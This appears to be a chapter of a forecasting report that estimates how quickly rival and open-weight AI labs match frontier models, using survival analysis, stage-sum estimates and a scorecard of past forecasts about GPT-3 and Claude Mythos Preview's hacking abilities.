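For five open-weight models, Raschka calculated how long after the first proprietary model with the same score the weights came out. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Lab B has little compute, so the Kimi models and R1 seem the best comparisons. Their median lag is 95 days, the same as for all five. Most of the other measurements in the previous chapter are between four and ten months.

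A lag taken from a fitted trend needs more care. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a human expert. It estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would match today's closed models in only about three months and catch up with the leading models in about 11. A forecaster who finds that implausible has reason to doubt the doubling times too.

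Another problem with Raschka's five cases is that they include only models that had already caught up. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on his index, 368, while the best open-weight model had 337. That gap isn't in the list because nobody knows yet how long it will last.

### Counting rivals that haven't finished

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They can't record how long those patients will live, but they know that each one outlived the study. They call these cases right-censored and use survival analysis to include each one for as long as it was observed.

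Suppose six rivals try to match a model. Three succeed, after 4, 6 and 10 months. The other three are still trying when the data on them end, after 5, 8 and 12 months. At each success, the share of rivals still without a match falls in proportion to the number still under observation:

| Month | Event | Rivals under observation | Share without a match afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A rival succeeds | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
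| 5 | Data on one rival end | 5 | 83% |
| 6 | A rival succeeds | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 8 | Data on one rival end | 3 | 63% |
| 10 | A rival succeeds | 2 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The share falls below half in month 10, so the median lag is 10 months. The three successes average 6.7 months, so a forecast based on them alone would be more than three months too short.

#### Raff's 255 papers

The best-known attempt to apply this to machine learning is Raff (2019), *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, which grew out of Raff's programming library. He tried to implement the methods of 255 papers himself, without looking at the original developers' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, with some leeway for differences in speed. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 64%. The longest successful attempt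 took four and a half years, with interruptions.

Raff reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, the field that language models come from. But he failed with all ten papers that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. Whether the original researchers had released their code made no significant difference, but he never looked at that code. Answers to his questions seemed to matter much more. He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. A reply may have supplied a missing detail or just encouraged him to keep going.

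Because some attempts took years, he suggested asking how long reproduction takes rather than whether it succeeds. His example was GPT-2, which OpenAI had partly withheld and others were then trying to reproduce.

Raff (2020) followed this up in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*. He had recorded when he started on each paper, and his code history showed when he had finished, which gave him times for 90 of the 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8, because a few papers took years. He treated the 93 failures as right-censored. He hadn't recorded how long he spent on them, so he assumed 218.8 days for each, and got similar results with 53.5.

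Counting the failures makes the median time much longer. By day 54 he had reproduced half of the 90 successes, but only a quarter of all 183 papers in the analysis. He never reproduced more than half of the 183, so the median for all attempts must be more than 218.8 days, at least four times the median for the successes. This overstates the difference somewhat, because he had to leave out 72 successes that had no dates.

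Raff then used a Cox model to estimate which features of a paper speed up its reproduction. The model describes the hazard, which is the chance that someone will reproduce a paper in the next short interval if nobody has done so yet:

hazard = h(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the baseline hazard, which can change over time, the x's are features of the paper, and each β measures the strength of one feature's effect. A feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at all times. "Excellent" readability multiplied the hazard by 4.46 and "low" readability by 0.27. Raff reads these factors as changes in the reproduction time, which is exactly right only if the baseline hazard is constant. He also defined readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, so the result is partly true by definition.

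#### What carries over to frontier models

Raff's times themselves don't apply to a frontier lab. He worked alone, on and off, mostly on methods that run on a desktop computer, and he wasn't competing with anyone. A frontier lab has large teams, and its delays come mainly from waiting for chips and training runs.

His failure to replicate any of the ten papers that needed a cluster suggests that a rival lab might struggle too, since every frontier model needs one. But ten papers is a small sample. Even if he had a one-in-four chance of replicating each, he would have failed with all ten about 6% of the time. Frontier labs also employ specialists in running clusters, and he had none.

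The method applies to new cases better than the numbers do. A list of replication lags should include labs that are still trying and labs that gave up, with the time each had spent. It should also give the median, because a few very long attempts can pull the mean far above the typical case.

Survival analysis assumes that a lab that drops out of the data would have had the same chance of replicating the model as those that remain. If labs tend to quit because they are doing badly, the estimated lag will be too short. The estimate describes how long a lab needs if it keeps trying, so a forecaster has to account separately for the chance that it stops.

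### Why the sum is longer than the measured lags

The stages for Lab B add up to between 11 and 18 months, while most measured lags are between four and ten months. Part of the difference comes from an error in the sum, and part from Lab B being worse off than the labs whose lags were measured.

Adding 4.5 months for training makes the forecast too long for any rival with a programme already under way. Scher's rates of 20× and 60× compare the release dates of models, so they already include each follower's training time. At 20×, a model with a tenth of the compute should come out 9.2 months after the original. The extra 4.5 months apply only to a rival that learns of each new method from another lab's finished model and then starts its own run. Without the extra months, the three totals are 13.2, 9.2 and 6.7 months, and the last two fit the measurements.

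Real rivals' budgets also tend to grow. If Lab B's budget in FLOP quadrupled every year, as it would if its spending kept up with investment in the industry, all three totals would be between 9.5 and 11 months. The choice of rate would hardly matter because the growing budget would close much of the compute gap.

The gap between real labs' training runs may also be smaller than the gap between their budgets. Epoch AI found that the training compute of Chinese and open models had not fallen very far behind the frontier, although the companies' total spending differed tenfold. A lab with less money can give its main run a larger share of its chips. If the gap in training compute were threefold instead of tenfold, the total at 20× would be 8.9 months. This explains why real lags are short, but it is no reason to shorten the forecast for Lab B, whose training run is ten times smaller.

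Some of the measured lags are probably too short, because public benchmarks seem to overstate followers' capabilities. The 8–10 months on private benchmarks are close to the 9.2 months that the 20× rate predicts. The measurements also track whichever open-weight lab is best at the time, while Lab B is a single company.

### Ranges instead of points

None of these inputs is known precisely, so the table below gives each one a low, a middle and a high value, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. These probabilities are a common shortcut for a quantity that has about a 10% chance of being below the low value and a 10% chance of being above the high one. In the middle case, Lab B's compute budget now grows by 1.5× a year, the rate at which a fixed sum of money buys more compute as chips improve. With every input at its middle value, the total is 12.6 months.

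| Input | Low, middle and high values | Total if only this input varies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly catch-up gain | 5×, 20×, 80× | 10–18 months |
| Compute gap | 5, 10, 20 | 10–15 months |
| Yearly growth of the budget | 0.63×, 1.5×, 4× | 11–15 months |
| Run and post-training | 3.5, 4.5, 7 months | 12–15 months |
| All four | 81 combinations | 9–21 months |

In the last row, the median of the 81 combinations is 13 months, and 80% of the probability lies between 9 and 21 months. If Lab B already has a programme under way, and the training run and post-training add no time, the median drops to 8 months and the 80% interval becomes about 5–17 months.

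The forecast is most sensitive to the catch-up gain, especially at low values. A gain of 5× instead of 20× adds almost six months, while 80× saves only a little over two. The table's range is narrower than Scher's 80% interval of 2× to 200×, which would give totals from 9 to 30 months with the other inputs fixed. A better estimate of this rate would therefore improve the forecast more than an exact count of Lab B's chips.

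The calculation treats the inputs as independent, but they aren't. A chip shortage would both widen the compute gap and slow budget growth, so the true interval is probably wider than the calculated one.

Which part of the interval to use depends on the decision. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders who planned for the median of 13 months would have an even chance of being too late, so they should plan for nine months or less.

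### Weighing the two estimates

A simple way to combine the two estimates is to average the probabilities they give for the same date. The stage sum gives Lab B about a 40% chance of matching the model within 12 months and an 80% chance within 18. Suppose a forecaster concludes from past cases, after allowing for unfinished ones, that the chances are 80% and 95%, and that there is a 10% chance that Lab B gives up or changes its plans.

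| | Within 12 months | Within 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stage sum | 40% | 80% |
| Comparable cases | 80% | 95% |
| Average | 60% | 88% |
| With a 10% chance of giving up | 54% | 79% |

Averaging the probabilities keeps the disagreement visible, whereas averaging 13 months with seven would hide it. The weights don't have to be equal. Past cases deserve more weight if the rival has followed the leaders closely for years and little has changed. The stage sum deserves more if the rival is a newcomer. It also deserves more if the leaders have just begun to restrict access to their models, because the past lags date from when followers could learn from those models more easily.

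### A question that can be settled

A forecast is only useful as a test of the method if people will later agree on whether it came true. It therefore has to name the model, the rival, the test and the date. For example:

*Will Moonshot release a model by June 30, 2027, that scores at least 368 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index?*

The number is Claude Fable 5.2's score on December 3, 2026. Raschka chose this index because the better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next. The question uses the number rather than "the score of Claude Fable 5.2" so that a later correction can't change the target. It should also specify whether a model counts once customers can use it or only once its weights are public. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that found developers were taking longer to release weights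 after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. The question also needs a rule in case Artificial Analysis never tests the model.

Neither company has published its training compute, so this forecast relies mostly on comparable cases. The deadline is almost seven months after Raschka's measurement, which is longer than any of his five lags, and Moonshot's last two models were 95 and 64 days behind. That suggests a probability well above half, perhaps 80%. The estimate shouldn't be much higher, because the five cases include only models that caught up.

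The forecaster should also write down in advance which events would change the estimate, and by how much. For Lab B, with a budget that isn't growing, the effects would be:

| Event | At 3× a year, plus distillation | At 20× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lab B gets enough new chips to double its run | 7.6 months earlier | 2.8 months earlier |
| Lab A withholds its model, and Lab B loses a threefold saving | 12 months later | 4.4 months later |
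| Lab B pauses its training run for two months | 2 months later | 2 months later |

A pause during the wait might not delay Lab B at all, provided it could still run its experiments. If Lab A paused, Lab B would still have the same model to replicate, because that model is already out.

Political decisions can affect several inputs at once. @IT reports that in late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Sanctions could make chips harder to get, and a ban would reduce the revenue that pays for them. Either would be a reason to lower the 80% for Moonshot.

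The estimate should change as time passes without a replication. At the start, Lab B's chance of matching the model within 18 months was 79%. If it hasn't done so after 12 months, its chance of succeeding in the next six is 54%, according to the last row of the combined forecast.

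## How past forecasts compared with what happened

Lab B is invented, so nobody can check the forecast for it. A few people have made real forecasts of this kind, and some are now old enough to judge. The earlier ones concern GPT-3. Most of the recent ones concern Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release.

### GPT-3's followers

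EleutherAI's founders hoped to have a model like GPT-3 as soon as August 2021, but the model they finished five months after that was much smaller. They seem to have assumed they would get all the chips they had been promised.

Cottier's boldest forecast, from late 2022, was that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. About ten had built one in the previous two years, and the Chinchilla formula had since cut the cost of such a model to about a third. Because small budgets are much more common than large ones, he assumed that ten times as many developers, or 100, could afford one at the lower cost. He reduced this to 20 because he expected many of them to lack the skill.

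The reduction for skill matters more than anything else in the calculation, and Cottier based it on intuition. The forecast is also hard to score. A count of everyone who used as much compute as OpenAI would miss developers who succeeded with less. It is also unclear whether to count companies that adapted an open model, since they had the capability but hadn't built it. Without an agreed list of developers, nobody can say whether Cottier's estimate of 20 was close.

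His forecast about secrecy is easier to judge. He was 70% confident that in each year from 2023 the three leading developers would publish less openly, on average, than they did in 2022. That seems to have held every year. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture in 2023 and o1's training method in 2024, Google DeepMind reportedly introduced its embargo in 2025, and the leading American labs now rarely publish their methods. This record is only weak evidence that 70% was too cautious. If each year had a separate 70% chance, the forecast would hold in all four years 24% of the time. The years also aren't independent, since a lab that has become secretive tends to stay that way.

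Cottier also gave a 70% chance that, for five years, at least one developer that wanted to spread its models would remain able to match the best results within a year. This was roughly right, since DeepSeek-R1 followed o1 by four months and open models have mostly stayed less than a year behind. Read strictly, though, the forecast had failed by 2024, because DeepSeek-V2 reached GPT-4's level on the Epoch Capabilities Index about 14 months after GPT-4 came out.

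He thought it more likely than not that this supply of open models would shrink substantially after those five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead or because the open developers would decide that releasing their models was too risky. That forecast doesn't apply until late 2027, but there are early signs of the second reason. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use its GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. Z.ai soon released the weights, and by October Epoch AI was listing it as the best open-weight model for hacking.

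### The forecasts for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave about 50 organisations access to find and repair flaws in their software. The model was good at two things a hacker needs to do: finding weaknesses in programs and writing exploits, which are code that uses a weakness to make a program do something it shouldn't.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a big advance in finding weaknesses, because earlier models were already good at that.

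In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". No outcome could prove that wrong. Other statements from the next two months gave numbers:

- Alex Stamos, who once led security at Facebook, gave open-weight models "something like six months" to catch up in finding bugs. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted him in April.
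- CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point*, an April article from the Council on Foreign Relations, relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic.
- Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, also in April, that open models usually reproduce a closed lab's capability after 6–18 months.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed on May 5 that other AI labs were one to three months behind and Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*.
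- On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company expected many other AI companies to have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's estimate of one to three months and his company's later estimate of 6 to 12 months can both be right, because he was talking about how far behind other labs were at the time, and the company was talking about when many companies will have such a model.

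### Closed rivals

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview. Lichtenberg notes that GPT-5.5 did almost as well in a British government test of a complete attack. If that counts as a match, CFR's forecast of six months was more than five months too long.

Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was very close to an early internal version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which some evaluators had tested, but well below the version that partners received in April. Several of the tests used to compare the two models were too easy to show the difference. A harder test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in a browser and gives credit for each of 16 steps towards taking full control. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

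Epoch AI's trend gives a rough estimate of how long OpenAI would have needed to match the stronger version. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview seven, so OpenAI was about four months of normal progress behind. At that pace it would have caught up in August, two months earlier than CFR's figure implies and at the very end of Amodei's range, if that range starts on the day he spoke.

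OpenAI had probably matched Mythos Preview by November, seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, although no published score shows when. In November, OpenAI was offering a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. It found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Amodei had said in May that Mythos found almost 300 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The two counts can't be used to rank the models, because many of the easier flaws had presumably been fixed before GPT-6 Cyber was tested.

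Anthropic's rivals had caught up in general ability. PYMNTS reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. At least two other companies were at or near the frontier when Anthropic's window of 6 to 12 months began on December 2. Anthropic didn't define "many" or "Mythos-class", so it's unclear whether two companies count as "many" or whether Google's model is "Mythos-class" at hacking.

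### Open-weight rivals

Stamos's six-month forecast for finding bugs looks roughly right. On November 23, the Israeli company A Security published a test in which models investigated the same 100 leads in web applications with 14 planted flaws each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. Both matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

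The applications were new, so no model could have seen them in training. But A Security didn't test any of Anthropic's models, and following up a list of leads is easier than searching a large program from scratch. The gap open models had to close may also have been smaller than Stamos thought. Epoch AI cites a startup, AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

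The evidence on exploits is less clear. In CyberGym, a common test, the model gets a description of an old flaw and must produce an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired version. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August, according to Axios, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83.1%. By that measure, an open model caught up in four months, faster than anyone on the list had forecast for open or Chinese models.

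CyberGym is a poor test of this forecast, though. Epoch AI thinks the best models have essentially reached the highest score possible on it, partly because some task descriptions are too vague to work from. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the closed frontier. If the lag is counted back from August, when the model came out, GLM-5.3 was level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. If it is counted back from October, the comparison is with the frontier between mid-March and mid-April, and GLM-5.3 might just have matched Mythos Preview.

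A later test by the company Vals suggests that open models were still behind at long cyberattacks. Vals built two simulated company networks for the models to break into. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, achieved 81% of the goals and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21.

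Open models had probably not matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by early December, eight months after the announcement. If Stamos's six-month forecast was about exploits, it was probably too short. Amodei's range for Chinese models runs until May 2027 and Lambert's for open models until October 2027, so neither forecast has been proved wrong yet.

By a rough calculation, open models might match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after its announcement. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, so the trend reaches its level in November 2026. AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and the calculation assumes that they keep following the trend at that distance. With Epoch AI's full interval for the size of the jump, the range is 7 to 20 months. A forecaster who used the lag alone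 would have expected a match between August and November 2026, which illustrates AISI's warning that its lag couldn't predict when open models would repeat the jump.

#### The cost of running such a model

Lambert thought that an open Mythos might do less harm than people feared, because few attackers could afford to run it. He guessed that leading models like Claude Opus 4.6 had 3–5 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for the largest open models, and that Mythos was perhaps twice the size of those leading models. He estimated that running a model with 8 trillion parameters would take around 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to rely on these numbers.

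By late 2026, capable hacking models had become much cheaper to use than that. The Vals test cost $2–3 per attempt with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Starting from a published fix is easier than starting from nothing, and an attacker can pay a hosting company by the token instead of renting 100 chips for a day. Lambert may still be right about a model as strong as Mythos Preview, but attackers can do a lot of harm with weaker ones.

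### Did open models fall further behind?

In the same April article, Lambert expected the best open models to fall further behind the best closed ones in overall capability "in the near future". He thought these open models still could not work reliably as agents in many different situations.

Within four months, other analysts disagreed about agents. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By contrast, they said, nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

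The lag in months hasn't clearly grown since April. CAISI's estimate of it fell between April and June, though the two estimates used partly different tests, and by Raschka's count Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag than Kimi K3.

The gap in points looks much worse. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index's method a few weeks earlier, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the tests it added, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Part of the 18-point gap therefore comes from the new tests. The rest could come from faster progress by the leaders, which wouldn't necessarily lengthen the lag in months.

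In August, Lambert offered an explanation in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. American labs spend months testing a finished model before they release it, and Chinese labs use those months to keep raising their benchmark scores. He thought this was probably the main reason Chinese models stayed at the frontier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely had far better models in-house. His April forecast could therefore be right about the models labs have trained but wrong about those they have released. He didn't say which he meant or give a date, which makes the forecast harder to judge.

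### The trend line that reached zero

In June 2026, a chart circulating on Twitter showed that the lag between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the best-fitting straight line and found that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026, when open models would be as good as closed ones.

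Dborin didn't believe that open models were catching up. He repeated the analysis for 18 tests from the same company and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months throughout the period. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag grew moderately.

On December 3, Raschka published measurements showing that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. He used the Progress Index, a different index from the same company, so this isn't an exact test of the straight-line forecast. But the Intelligence Index showed an 18-point gap a few days earlier, so the lag wasn't zero there either. The straight-line forecast was about three months too short, and Dborin's flat average was about two months too long.

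The true error could be larger. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the Progress Index has the same bias, the real lag in December was closer to six months, and the flat average was a much better forecast.

A straight line fits a lag badly, partly because the date it reaches zero depends heavily on which models it passes through. By yaroslavvb's figures for the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026. A line through these two points reaches zero in September 2026. Replacing V4 Pro with GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, moves the date to the spring of 2027.

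The line also implies that the lag shrinks by almost half a month every month, so open models would have to cover nearly a month and a half of the leaders' progress each month. At that rate, they would be almost three months ahead half a year after catching up. The lag is more likely to level off above zero, because followers have less to copy as they get closer.

The tests change too. Cloutier and colleagues consider it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark comes from a particular era. As the leaders approach the maximum score on an old test, they have little room to pull ahead, so the followers appear to close in. When the evaluator adds harder tests, the gap reopens and the trend breaks, though neither group of labs caused the change.

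The lag on any one day depends on how recently a follower released a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind by December 3, just because time had passed. A forecast for a specific day can be wrong by a month for this reason alone.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Position in December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, own copy of GPT-3 | 2021 | August 2021 | Much smaller model in January 2022 | At least 5 months too short |
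| Cottier, new developers of GPT-3-like models | 2022 | 20 by August 2024 | No agreed count | Not scored |
| Cottier, less open publication | 2022 | 70% likely | True so far | None so far |
| Cottier, an open developer stays within a year | 2022 | 70% likely | Missed once, at 14 months | 2 months too short |
| CFR, OpenAI matches Mythos | April 2026 | 6 months | Nearly matched within a month, probably fully by November | Up to 5 months too long |
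| Amodei, other labs match Mythos | May 2026 | 1–3 months | Same | Roughly right |
| Stamos, open models match at finding bugs | April 2026 | 6 months | Probably matched | Roughly right |
| Amodei, Chinese models match Mythos | May 2026 | 6–12 months | Probably not matched at exploits | Open until May 2027 |
| Lambert, open models match Mythos | April 2026 | 6–18 months | Probably not matched at exploits | Open until October 2027 |
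| Anthropic, many companies match Mythos | June 2026 | 6–12 months | At least one probably has | Open until June 2027 |
| Lambert, open models fall further behind | April 2026 | "Near future" | Mixed | No deadline |
| Trend line, lag falls to zero | June 2026 | December 3, 2026 | About 3 months | 3 months too short |

The forecasts erred in both directions. EleutherAI was too optimistic about its own project, as people often are when they plan unfamiliar work. CFR's estimate was too long, at least for a near match, because OpenAI already had a strong model almost ready. DeepMind responded quickly to GPT-3 for a similar reason. Forecasters who don't know what a rival has in training should allow for a much shorter lag than the rival's public models suggest.

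#### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest method is to assume that the next lag will equal the last one. Nobody on the list published such a forecast, but repeated measurements by the same group show how it would have done:

| Measured by | Earlier lag | Later lag | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 3 months (to October 2025) | 4 months (January–May 2026) | 1 month too short |
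| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (2026) | 2–3 months too long |
| CAISI, general ability | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | 2 months too long |

These errors are one to three months, and the trend line's error was about three months. Four comparisons can't establish which method is better, and the groups changed some of their procedures between measurements. Assuming the lag won't change also has the advantage of never predicting a lag of zero or less. But it would be a poor guide after a jump like Mythos, as the calculation for open models showed, because the followers then have more catching up to do than usual.

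#### Why the record is thin

Six of the twelve forecasts are about the same model, Mythos Preview. If it had been easier to copy, most of the six would have been too long, so they amount to little more than one test. The forecasts are also selectively reported, because reporters quote people with striking views. Many of the forecasters had an interest in the answer. Anthropic was asking companies to fix their software quickly, Stamos works for a security firm, and Lambert was arguing against restrictions on open models.

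Vague wording makes several of the forecasts look better than they may be. When Amodei said that Chinese models were 6 to 12 months behind, he could have meant that they had reached Anthropic's level of 6 to 12 months earlier. If so, he was right when he spoke, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Yoshua Bengio's estimate of roughly six months, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, also described the current lag. But Lichtenberg reports that Amodei also described his figure as roughly the time left to repair all the flaws that Mythos and similar models were finding. That makes his figure a forecast about Mythos, and it could still prove too short.

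Wide ranges are also easy to hit. Lambert's range of 6–18 months covers most of the lags measured for open models, plus another eight months. That is reasonable for someone very unsure, but a hit would be weak evidence of his skill.

Only Cottier gave probabilities. A probability forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A few such scores depend mostly on luck, and it would take dozens of settled forecasts to tell whether events a forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

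Scher and Shah came closer to a proper test by predicting how little compute someone would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp within a year. They specified the model, the index and the amount of compute, so anyone who can estimate the training compute of later models can check whose prediction was more accurate.

The Mythos forecasts could have been just as precise. AISI has a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. When Epoch AI reviewed the results in June, no other model had completed it. A forecaster could ask whether an open-weight model will complete it in at least three of ten attempts by April 7, 2027, a year after the announcement. The estimate of 11 to 14 months suggests a probability of perhaps 40%.
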